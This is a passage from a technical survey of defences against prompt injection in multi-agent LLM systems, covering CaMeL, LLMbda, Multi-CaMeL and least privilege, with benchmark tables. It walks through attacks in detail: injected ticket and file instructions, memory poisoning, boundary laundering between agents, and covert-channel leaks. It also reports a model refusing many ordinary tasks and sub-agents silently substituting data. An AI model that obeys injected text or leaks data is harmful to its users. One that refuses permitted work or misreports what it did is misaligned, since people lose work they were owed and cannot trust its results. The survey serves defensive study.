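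CaMeL can catch the simplest version by treating a call inside a condition as dependent on that condition. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show that CaMeL's interpreter misses a less direct version, which researchers first described in the 1970s. In this version, the program uses two flags that both start true and public. If the balance is above a threshold, it sets the first flag to false. If the first flag is still true, it sets the second to false. It then sends a message if the second flag is true.

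| | Balance above the threshold | Balance below it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| First flag | False, with a secret label | True, still public |
| Second flag | True, still public | False, still public |
| Message | Sent | Not sent |

The second flag reveals whether the balance is above the threshold, but its label is public in both cases. When the balance is high, the flag stays true because the program skips the instruction that would change it, and the interpreter raises the label only when it runs that instruction. To be safe, the interpreter would have to account for what the program might have done on the other branch.

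The other leak that Garby and colleagues describe is in the loop around the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL's planner tries again, and an ordinary Python loop with no labels manages the retries. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the result can reveal something about that secret. Most systems of this kind leak one bit this way, but an untracked loop can test the secret against a new threshold on each retry. Twenty such tests are enough to identify a whole number below one million. CaMeL censors error messages before passing them back, which helps but does not guarantee that the secret stays hidden.

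Both leaks need a program of a particular form, and an outsider can't simply supply one because CaMeL's planner writes its programs from the user's request. Garby and colleagues show that the labels don't guarantee secrecy for every program the planner might write, but they don't show that attackers have exploited the gaps. They also mention in a footnote that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a piece of text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. This fault may matter more in practice, because programs that write messages routinely insert such values.

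Peters-Gill and colleagues extend CaMeL to several agents. They acknowledge that their system inherits the problem with skipped instructions, and they call for better tracking in the interpreter.

### What LLMbda proves

Garby and colleagues propose an alternative called LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. An LLMbda program can start, branch or clear conversations with a model. Every value and conversation has a label, and code in a model's reply runs with the label of the conversation it came from. A programmer can write the dual-model pattern in LLMbda, so it doesn't have to be a fixed part of the system.

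Their main theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that data an observer isn't allowed to see has no effect on what the observer does see. Because a language model's replies are partly random, the theorem is stated in terms of probabilities. If two starting points differ only in data hidden from the observer, the observer's possible results have the same probabilities in both cases, apart from differences that unfinished runs could account for. The theorem also covers integrity, meaning that untrusted text can't affect any value with a trusted label.

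The exception for unfinished runs is necessary because a program may stop when a check fails, and that failure can depend on a secret. If the two cases fail to finish with probabilities $d_1$ and $d_2$, the distance between the results that the observer can see, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

$$\frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

With failure rates of 2% and 4%, the results could differ by at most 0.03. This bound applies to a single run, so an outside program that kept restarting the agent could learn more. Garby and colleagues therefore put the retries inside the language, where the labels cover them.

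The proof holds however well or poorly the model resists injected instructions. It assumes that a model's replies depend only on the conversation it receives, and it covers only data sources and tools that are part of the program. The guarantee is useful only if someone labels the sources correctly and puts checks on the sensitive tools. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorems, and they apply to the interpreter that actually runs the agents.

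### Raising trust on purpose

Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data. LLMbda has an explicit instruction for this, `endorse`, which changes a value's integrity label from untrusted to trusted. In one example, an agent sorts an email into a category and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted text, so the program endorses the category. If the program first checks that the category is on a fixed list, the sender can only choose among the options on that list.

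FIDES would allow such a value through a policy, but Garby and colleagues argue that a reviewer then can't tell an intended exception from a leak. In LLMbda, every exception appears in the program's text.

Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value can't expose a secret, because endorsement affects integrity but not confidentiality. Endorsement also has no effect in code that runs in an untrusted context, so a program assembled from an attacker's text can't mark itself as trusted. This protection is lost if the text was endorsed earlier, and they sketch a variant that blocks endorsement of anything derived from an already endorsed value.

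An account number on a bill can't be limited to a short list of allowed values. When an agent marks one as trusted, the basis for that trust is the user's request to pay whatever the bill says.

### The banking tests

To test LLMbda, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A model first writes a program and retries on artificial data until the program works. The program runs on the real account only after that, so nothing in the account can influence the retries. The model may include `endorse` instructions, but it must write them before anything reads untrusted data.

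The test combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times on each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. The researchers also ran CaMeL on two of the models, although some of its attacked runs didn't finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack, of 48 | Successful attacks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 0 of 432 |
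| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |

Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, but both were the same attack on the same task, and it succeeded in two of its three runs on GPT-5.2. The user told the agent to make a payment as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a forged bill from a real one in the same file. Without `endorse`, the agent blocks the forged payment but would also block a genuine one.

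In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the agent's plan would never include. Fixing the plan in advance should defeat those attacks without any labels. The labels could have changed the outcome in the other 47 pairs, which account for 423 of the 1,296 runs.

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off. But the test included only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error for GPT-5.2 were about 19 and 23 percentage points, and a large difference could have gone undetected.

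Turning on CaMeL's checks roughly halved the number of completed tasks on both models. Its policies block some actions the tasks require, such as paying a bill based on details in a file. Randori can endorse those details, and it enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. The comparison therefore shows how much work strict policies can prevent, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of Randori's sounder tracking. With `endorse` removed, Randori completed five or six fewer tasks out of 48.

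With its label checks off, CaMeL let through only five attacks in 622 completed runs. Separating the planner from untrusted text stopped nearly all the attacks, so these tests offer little evidence of how much the checks add. In two of the five, the planner had written a program that read a file and carried out whatever instructions it found there. This let untrusted text direct the system's actions, which the design was meant to prevent, and only a check at the tool could have caught it.

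### Machine-checked verdicts on labelled designs

In his November 2026 proofs, Dongol uses a standard that suits agents whose job includes disclosing information. He compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys injected text. An agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker tell apart only secrets that the attacker could also have told apart by sending the reference agent some input. An assistant that shares its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, because an attacker could have learned them by requesting a meeting.

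Three of his verdicts concern the earlier dual-model example, in which a reader sees the user's private notes alongside an attacker's email.

| Design | Verdict | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No labels | Leaks | The reader can quote the notes in its reply |
| Labels in the style of CaMeL | Secure, whatever the reader does | The program refuses to send the reply |
| The same labels, with a plan that branches on the reader's answer | Leaks | The choice of message reveals something about the notes |

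The second design is secure only because it does nothing useful. The notes were among the reader's inputs, so the reply is labelled private, and the program refuses it even if it is honest and doesn't mention the notes. Dongol's standard can't detect this problem because the reference agent runs under the same checks and does no better. He recommends measuring task success separately. The second design also leaks if the attacker can see the contents of refused messages, for example in a log.

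In the third design, the program sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0. Both are public constants, so both pass the check, but a corrupted reader can make the choice depend on the notes. This is branch steering that also reveals a secret. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent it by labelling values with the conditions they depend on, but Dongol didn't model that mode.

He also proves a more general result about the strictest form of the integrity rule. If a program permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, the agent is secure whatever its plan. The proof assumes that each injected instruction leads to a single tool call, and that secrets don't affect when the model follows it.

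A system that returns the tools can be attacked through the agent's memory, as in a reported attack on ChatGPT's memory feature. In Dongol's simplified model of the attack, a web page gets the agent to store an instruction in its long-term memory. The next session starts with an empty context and a full set of tools, then loads the memory without treating it as untrusted. The stored instruction can then make the agent send out the user's new messages. A builder should store a label with everything an agent remembers, or treat the whole memory as untrusted whenever the agent loads it.

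### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has started adding labels to developer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A service can attach labels to its results in a field that MCP messages have for extra information. An agent program that doesn't support the labels can ignore them and work as before.

GitHub's MCP server can now label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The labels address an attack in which someone posts an issue in a public repository asking for information from a private one. Once a coding agent has read from both kinds of repository, its context counts as untrusted and private, and a policy stops it from posting publicly. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue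 without asking the user.

These labels are coarse. A private repository can easily contain text from outside, such as a customer's bug report that an employee has pasted in, and GitHub's labels would mark that text as trusted.

Confidentiality labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about the figures, which he isn't yet allowed to see. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't answer Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have replied to him by itself.

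Support for labels is still partial. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for them, but only for selected GitHub tools and no other MCP servers. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, can hide untrusted results in variables, provide a reader to query them, and check labels before each call. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels for services that don't provide them. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and write a policy or choose a ready-made one.

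## Keeping instructions and data apart when one agent calls another

CaMeL's labels follow a value through one agent's program. When that agent calls another, it sends a message in plain language, and the second agent treats the whole message as its user's request. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL separately in every agent does not make a system secure, and they designed a different way for agents to call one another.

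### Three protected agents and an extra email

Suppose each of the three agents in the applicant example has its own planner, reader and interpreter. One applicant has hidden in his record a request for an additional email.

1. The coordinator's planner reads the user's request and writes a program. The program asks the database agent for the applicants, has a reader summarise the answer, and calls the notification agent with the summary inside the message.
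2. The database agent's planner reads the coordinator's question and writes a program that calls `query_sql` and returns the rows. It never sees the rows, so the applicant can't add a query.
3. The coordinator's interpreter stores the report and the summary as labelled values, which the coordinator's planner doesn't see either.
4. The interpreter inserts the summary into the message and calls the notification agent, whose planner reads all of it as instructions. The instructions now seem to include an email, so the planner writes a program that calls both `send_slack_message` and `send_email`.

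Each agent did what CaMeL requires. The notification agent's plan depended only on its instructions, but a stranger had written part of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues introduced the term "boundary laundering" for this. In the OMNI-LEAK experiments, a weak model's paraphrase disguised the attacker's request. Here the request needs no disguise, because its place in the message alone gives it the user's authority.

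A policy on the email tool might not catch the extra call, because the attacker's address is no longer labeled as untrusted. The notification agent's planner copies the address into its own program, and the interpreter treats everything the planner writes there as trusted.

Security researchers noticed the problem before anyone had a proof. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) describes agents as "confused deputies laundering malicious data from other agents", and reports that attacks worked even when individual agents had strong defences against injection.

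Marking the whole message as untrusted would stop the attack, but it would also leave the notification agent with no instructions, because a planner must not read untrusted text. So the coordinator has to send the user's part of the message separately from the applicant's part.

### Why separate guarantees do not add up

Many security properties don't compose, meaning that a system can lack them even when all its parts have them. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), McCullough showed in 1987 that noninterference, which LLMbda guarantees for a whole program, can fail in a system built by connecting parts that each satisfy it.

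Peters-Gill and colleagues make a similar claim about control-flow integrity. Take any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. The system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually. Their proof needs an assumption about what the agents can do, which they call expressivity:

- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
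- For any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent call the first and then use its result in what it sends to the second. Sub-agents count as tools here, and both calls may go to the same one.

The proof starts with an agent that can call the untrusted tool. Because there are at least two agents, this one has either a sub-agent below it or an agent above it.

If a coordinator has a tool and a sub-agent, at least one request will make it call the tool and then write the sub-agent an instruction that depends on the result. This happens when a coordinator opens web pages itself and passes their text to a notification agent.

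When one agent calls another, the upper agent can ask the lower one to call a tool and report the result, then call it again with an instruction that depends on that report. For example, a user might ask who referred the best applicant and what the database holds on that person. The coordinator gets a name from the database agent and puts it into a second question to the same agent. If an applicant has written an instruction where the name should be, the database agent's planner will read it as part of the question. So even a coordinator with a single sub-agent can fail. The attack on the notification agent follows the same pattern, except that the second call goes to a different sub-agent.

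### Testing the assumption

The usual way of connecting agents lets a coordinator send any text to a sub-agent. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Tools*, an agent called as a tool takes one string of free text by default. Strands Agents, another toolkit, does the same and returns the sub-agent's answer as text.

A narrower interface can make either half of the assumption false. If the database agent can report only the number of applicants, no request can make it return the rows, so the first half is false. If the coordinator can send the notification agent only one fixed instruction, nothing from the database can affect that instruction, so the second half is false.

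A short list of permitted instructions is a less obvious case. Suppose the coordinator can tell the notification agent only that the shortlist is ready or that nobody was suitable. The choice can still depend on the database, so the assumption, read literally, holds. But the proof also assumes that an instruction influenced by untrusted data can carry a new plan, and neither of these sentences can.

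Toolkits let builders restrict what one agent can pass to another. Google's ADK does this with an input schema for the sub-agent, and OpenAI offers a similar option. A schema doesn't help if the sub-agent's model still reads free text from one of the fields. In OpenAI's example, a translation agent has a field for the text to translate, and the toolkit includes the fields in the sub-agent's input by default. A builder can override that step and leave the field out of what the model reads.

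The claim also establishes only that some request makes the system vulnerable, not that users often make such requests. For an attack to succeed, the attacker's text must reach the message, and the next planner must act on it. The claim doesn't apply to a system with one agent, so a builder whose job fits inside a single protected agent can avoid the problem by not dividing the job.

### A separate channel for data

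Multi-CaMeL, the protocol that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, splits each call to a sub-agent into a message and a set of opaque variables. With agents that are protected only singly, the coordinator's program might call the notification agent like this:

```python
notification_agent(
    message=f"Send Julie this summary on Slack: {summary}"
)
```

Under the protocol, the call becomes:

```python
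notification_agent(
    message="Send Julie the provided summary on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's planner reads the message and learns that a variable called `summary` exists, but doesn't see its contents. It writes a program that fetches the value and passes it on:

```python
text = get_variable("summary")
send_slack_message(recipient="Julie", message=text)
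```

Julie's name can stay in the message because the user supplied it. If the name had come from the database, the calling agent would have to pass it as a variable too.

Each planner's prompt includes an instruction to use the variables for anything that came from a tool. Since a planner might not follow it, the interpreter enforces two rules. First, a message to a sub-agent must not depend on the output of any tool, reliable or not, so a coordinator can't even copy a date from the company's own calendar into a message. Second, values keep their labels when they pass from one agent to another.

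The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The coordinator makes its plan only from the user's request and other trusted text. When that plan calls a sub-agent, the sub-agent makes its own plan from a message that no tool output has influenced. Repeating this down the hierarchy gives the whole system a single plan free of untrusted influence. Sub-agents' reports need no new rule, because the coordinator's interpreter already treats them as tool output and hides them from the planner.

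A single CaMeL agent keeps its control-flow integrity even if the builder turns off every policy, because its planner never receives tool output. With several agents, the interpreter must check every message to a sub-agent to preserve that integrity, whatever policies the builder has chosen.

The second rule makes policies work across the system. If only the hiring team may read the applicants' details, the notification agent can refuse to send them to anyone else, but only if the label arrives with the summary. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next. An agent allowed to read a document isn't necessarily allowed to send it, and any limit on who may receive the document has to apply to every later agent and tool.

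### What an attacker can still influence

Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing steps run (branch steering). In a harmless example from one of the published test runs, the user asked which sensors on an industrial chiller might reveal an overheating compressor. The coordinator's program got a list of sensors from one sub-agent and passed it as a variable to a second, which covered equipment failures. If the second sub-agent's report began with an error marker, the program would call it again with a simpler question that didn't use the list. Text in that report could trigger the repeat call, but it couldn't change the wording of the question.

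An attacker can also influence the contents of a permitted call. In another run, a user asked the system to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites, and mentioned that Dora would first need an invitation to the company's Slack. The coordinator's reader took Dora's email address from her website, and the Slack agent invited that address. Anyone able to edit the site could have substituted their own address and received the invitation without adding a step to the plan. Preventing this requires a policy on the invitation tool, such as asking the user to confirm any address that came from a web page.

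The variables can also pass through more models than necessary. In the same run, the Slack agent's program made three reader calls just to unwrap the name, address and message that the coordinator had sent. A reader that follows injected text can alter whatever it handles, so builders should pass variables as plain values that the program can use directly.

### Building a multi-agent test

AgentDojo tests a single agent, so Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo by dividing its tools among two to four sub-agents and putting a coordinator above them. They kept the original tasks and attacks, and paired each legitimate task with every attacker's goal in its group:

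| Group | Sub-agents | Legitimate tasks | Attacker's goals | Attacked runs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Workspace | Email, calendar, drive | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | Transactions, files, account | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | Slack, web | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Hotels, restaurants, car rental, assistant | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Total | | 97 | 35 | 949 |

Dividing the tools didn't make the ordinary tasks harder. Without any protection, the five models completed an average of 67.7% of them on AgentDojo and 67.6% on MultiAgentDojo. (The paper gives averages of 71.0% and 71.7%, which don't match the individual results in the same table.)

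The researchers tested each model on all 949 attacked runs in three configurations, using that model for every planner and reader. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Model | No protection | Each agent protected singly | Multi-CaMeL |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
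| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects limited ability, since it completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks and carrying out an attacker's task also takes some skill. Fable 5 often refused to do anything, which prevents attacks but also prevents it from completing ordinary tasks.

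GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so this test can't show any benefit from protecting it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that the model is immune. The attacks came with the benchmark and did not adapt to the model. In a large public competition, attackers who did adapt their injections succeeded against every leading model tested. The reason to protect a model like GPT-5.5 is therefore the risk of stronger attacks.

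### The nine attacks that got through

With each agent protected separately, about nine attacks succeeded in 4,745 runs, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is far fewer than a reader might expect from the proof. Many of the tasks probably never required a coordinator to put one tool's output into another agent's instructions. The attacks were also written for a single agent, and an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target the messages between them.

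All nine were cases of boundary laundering. One occurred with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the task about Dora's and Eve's websites. Each page contained an injected instruction to send a link to a third person. The web agent fetched the pages correctly. The coordinator's program then copied their full text into its instructions to the Slack agent, whose planner added a message to the third person for each website.

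All nine attacks depended on the one route that the protocol closes, which is better evidence for the protocol than the drop in successful attacks. Nine cases are too few to measure a rate precisely, and the protocol also made both models complete fewer ordinary tasks, which gives attacks fewer chances. But the models' task success fell by only about a third compared with single protection, and a proportional fall in attacks would have left about six still working.

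Peters-Gill and colleagues also publish a run of the same task in which multi-CaMeL blocks an attack and, by their description, completes the task. However, the coordinator's planner wrote the feedback before either page was opened, praising the "clean design" of a site it had no information about. The program took only Dora's email address from the pages. The attack was also different from the one that had succeeded. The run does show the Slack agent working from variables, but it would not have given a user real feedback.

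### The cost in completed work

The second test of usefulness was *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which is built from industrial maintenance data such as sensor readings and work orders. A coordinator directs four specialised sub-agents, and a language model judges the results. Peters-Gill and colleagues dropped 29 of the 141 tasks that nobody could complete as written, usually because the required data didn't exist. This test included no attacks.

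The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed on both benchmarks, with no attacks present.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: none | Singly | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: none | Singly | Multi-CaMeL |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
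| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
| Average | 79.5 | 57.9 | 54.7 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 35.5 |

On AssetOpsBench, protecting each agent individually lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the protocol lowered them by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding average drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

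Results varied widely around the 3.2-point average. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points under the protocol, while Flash Lite gained six and Fable 5 gained one. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the confidence intervals for the two kinds of protection overlap for every model, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. GPT-4.1 also lost 13 points on MultiAgentDojo, so its loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

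AssetOpsBench is also an easy test of communication between agents. Patel and colleagues designed 99 of its 141 tasks for a single sub-agent and the other 42 for several. In the single-agent tasks, the coordinator often has nothing from one sub-agent to pass to another, so the protocol has little to restrict.

The additional loss in task success was larger on MultiAgentDojo. Single protection lowered average success by 23.5 points, and the protocol lowered it by another 8.7, about a fifth of what remained. Together, they reduced the share of tasks the system completed from about two-thirds to about one-third. GPT-5.5 still completed 66%, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to about a quarter, a rate few companies would accept.

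Fable 5's results are hard to interpret because of its refusals. The paper reports that it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a test of attacks. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without protection and 84.4% with either kind, so the protocol itself caused no additional drop. But the 52 refusals can't all have come from the unprotected runs, because Fable 5 completed 67 of the 97 tasks in those runs. The researchers may have counted a task as refused if the model refused it in any of the three configurations. In that case, the 45 remaining tasks are an unusual selection, and the 84.4% is weak evidence of how the model would do on the rest.

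The stronger models lost less on average, but on AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 lost more under single protection than GPT-4.1 did. Builders should measure the loss on their own model and tasks instead of relying on either average.

### Why protected systems fail at ordinary tasks

Most failures under both kinds of protection occurred because the planner had to finish writing its program before any data arrived. Unlike an unprotected coordinator, a protected one can't add a step after reading a result. Fable 5 wrote the chiller program, including the backup question in case of an error, and a planner that foresees more problems will fail fewer tasks.

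Sub-agents also caused failures by substituting data without reporting the substitution. When one couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The coordinator's program then used the wrong data, because the planner had written the program before the sub-agent's report came back. A builder can reduce this by making each sub-agent return the machine and dates it used as separate fields, which the coordinator's program can compare with the request.

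Both kinds of protection also need better tool documentation than ordinary agents do. A planner that never sees a tool's output must be told the output's format in advance, or its program can't extract anything from the output. The benchmarks' tool descriptions didn't include this, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the full format of every tool's results. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

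### What the proof and the tests leave out

The tests used no policies beyond the separation of messages and data. The labels were passed along with the variables but never caused a tool call to be refused. The 0.0% therefore does not measure how well labels prevent leaks across several agents, or how many more tasks would fail under strict policies. In the LLMbda comparison, turning on the policies roughly halved the number of banking tasks that a single CaMeL agent completed.

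The guarantee also depends on the interpreter checking each message correctly. Multi-CaMeL inherits the problem with skipped instructions that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter, so a message could depend on a tool's output and still be labeled trusted. It doesn't retry a failed program, so it avoids the leak caused by repeated attempts. Before relying on the protocol, a builder should insert a harmless tool result into a message and confirm that the interpreter rejects the call.

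Even with a perfect interpreter, the proof covers only tree-shaped hierarchies, in which each sub-agent has one agent above it and communicates only by receiving a call and returning an answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the protocol could extend to a sub-agent that several others call, if each new caller starts a fresh conversation.

Retained history would weaken that arrangement. If a sub-agent keeps the conversation from an earlier call, its planner may read tool output from that call, even if the new message is clean. Strands Agents clears a sub-agent's conversation between calls by default, but a builder can preserve it with one setting. Someone using the protocol should leave that setting off or make sure the history contains no tool output.

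Shared memory creates the same problem without agents exchanging messages. One agent can save a summary of a web page, and another can later load it as fact. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can lose both the suspicious wording and the record of its source while keeping the part that triggers an action. The paper proposes labelling each memory and never letting summarising raise its trust level. These labels only help if they outlast the run. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. MemLineage instead attaches labels to the stored entries so that they survive into later sessions.

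Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, go further by hiding untrusted memories from the planner behind opaque variables. A hidden value can reach a sensitive tool only after a person or a checking model has approved that exact value for that tool. They proved this for a single user and checked the proof in Lean. An entry in shared memory needs no further approval once enough different users have approved it. In tests with up to 90 agents, no directly injected entry reached that status. However, the protection depends on the approvers' judgement, and an approval isn't limited to one task, so an address that someone approved for one email can be used in another.

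Keeping instructions and data apart is even harder when agents communicate as equals, because there is no single user whose request counts as the instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues offer a principle for these systems, that "crossing an agent boundary must not implicitly upgrade the trust of information", but no protocol or proof. Existing standards for communication between agents mostly address a different problem. Zhou and Zhang describe the Agent-to-Agent protocol as standardising how agents prove their identity and what broad permissions they have. This can establish which company's agent sent a message, but not which sentences in the message came from an untrusted web page.

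## Limiting each agent's permissions, credentials and interfaces

Multi-CaMeL depends on an interpreter with known gaps, and agents that communicate as equals have no comparable protocol. Builders should therefore assume that injected text will sometimes take control of an agent, and limit what that agent can then do.

The usual rule for limiting an agent's access is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that builders should treat an agent's model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. The model requests an action, and separate software called a reference monitor allows or refuses it according to a written policy. Tightening that policy never permits an action it previously prohibited,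 whereas adding a sentence to a model's instructions can have unintended effects.

The monitor has to check every request, whatever led to it. In a Trail of Bits demonstration, a browsing agent used a model to check web pages for attacks. The check missed an instruction hidden in a web address because the address came from the user, not a page. Trail of Bits recommends putting such controls in the program that connects the agents, so that the controls don't depend on any one agent's cooperation.

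### What a coordinator without tools can reach

A list of each agent's own tools understates what it can do. The coordinator in the applicant example has no tools except its two sub-agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues write the tool set of such a coordinator as empty. But the sub-agents follow its messages as they would a user's. If $T(a)$ is the set of tools that agent $a$ holds and $C(a)$ is the set of agents it can call, then the tools within its reach are

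$$R(a) = T(a) \cup \bigcup_{c \in C(a)} R(c)$$

For the coordinator, $R$ contains all the tools in the system: `query_sql`, `send_slack_message` and `send_email`. A corrupted coordinator can have one sub-agent read the database and the other send out the data.

The formula counts only direct calls. A corrupted database agent can't call the notification agent, but its report might cause the coordinator to make that call, unless the coordinator's planner never receives the report.

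If agents can call one another in a loop, each can indirectly do whatever the others can. In another Trail of Bits demonstration, a browsing agent could call a code-running agent, which could publish web pages for the browsing agent to visit. One malicious page led the code-running agent to create a second page, which planted a lasting instruction in the browsing agent's memory. Trail of Bits advises builders to avoid such loops and to ask first whether the job needs several agents.

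### Replacing general functions with narrow ones

A general function such as `send_email` accepts any address and any text. An assistant that only answers messages could instead have `reply_to_sender`, which accepts only the text and takes the address from the original message, so injected text can't redirect the reply to a third person. The reply could still carry private data to the sender, as in Dongol's example of the leaked notes.

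The company in the applicant example could make these changes:

- `get_applicants` replaces `query_sql`. It returns a fixed set of columns for one vacancy, through a database account that can only read the applicant table.
- `send_summary` replaces both messaging tools. Its only argument is the text of the message.
- The user picks the vacancy and the recipient from lists before any agent starts work, and the surrounding program fills them in.
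- The program allows one query and one message per request.

The table compares what each agent could do if an attacker controlled it completely.

| Corrupted agent | Before the changes | After the changes |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Coordinator | Have the database agent run any query its account permits, and have the notification agent send the results to anyone | Have a false summary of this vacancy's applicants sent to Julie |
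| Database agent | Read any table its account can open, and perhaps change or delete records; mislead the coordinator | Read this vacancy's applicants; mislead the coordinator |
| Notification agent | Send anything in its context to anyone by Slack or email; use a false failure notice to get more data from the coordinator | Send Julie one misleading message, or none |

A misleading message is still possible because the system has to be able to send Julie a summary, and permissions can't block false summaries while allowing honest ones. The company also loses flexibility, because someone must write a new function before a user can send the summary to two people or ask about another table.

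Builders can restrict memory in the same way. Trail of Bits gives the example of a weather agent that remembers the user's preferred temperature scale. If its memory accepts only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius", a web page can't store an instruction there.

### When a harmless agent recruits a stronger one

Now Assist, the set of AI agents in ServiceNow's business software, shows what can happen when agents are free to find one another. AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated an attack that went as follows:

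1. A user who could create support tickets, but not read other people's, hid an instruction in a ticket's description.
2. An administrator triggered an agent whose job was to read and categorise tickets.
3. The hidden text asked for the contents of another ticket, and invited the agent to find help if it couldn't do this alone.
4. The software found a second agent that could read and update records. This agent copied the private contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

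ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

Two default settings made the attack possible. Agents that were published to the same channel automatically joined one team and could discover one another, which gave the ticket-reading agent access to the whole team's capabilities. The agents also ran with the rights of the person who started the conversation, in this case an administrator, so access control failed for the same reason as in OMNI-LEAK.

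The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow said the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, recommends separating agents into teams so that those that read outsiders' text can't call those that change records. It also recommends requiring human approval for powerful tools. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents in use, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident, so the finding isn't evidence that criminals had used the method.

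A later ServiceNow flaw let attackers misuse agents without first injecting text. According to Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, an attacker who knew only an employee's email address could impersonate that employee, including an administrator, and trigger agent actions under their identity. ServiceNow issued updates for this flaw. GCVE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-12420*, classes it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". Limiting an agent's authority therefore also helps when the failure is in the login system.

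### Authority that shrinks at each delegation

An agent that runs with all of its user's rights has far more authority than most requests need. The surrounding program can instead issue a set of permissions for each job and reduce it every time one agent calls another:

$$A_{\text{sub-agent}} = A_{\text{coordinator}} \cap N_{\text{subtask}}$$

When an agent delegates a subtask, the sub-agent receives permission only for the actions in $A \cap N$, where $A$ is the set of actions the delegating agent may take and $N$ is the set the subtask requires. Delegation can therefore remove permissions but never add them.

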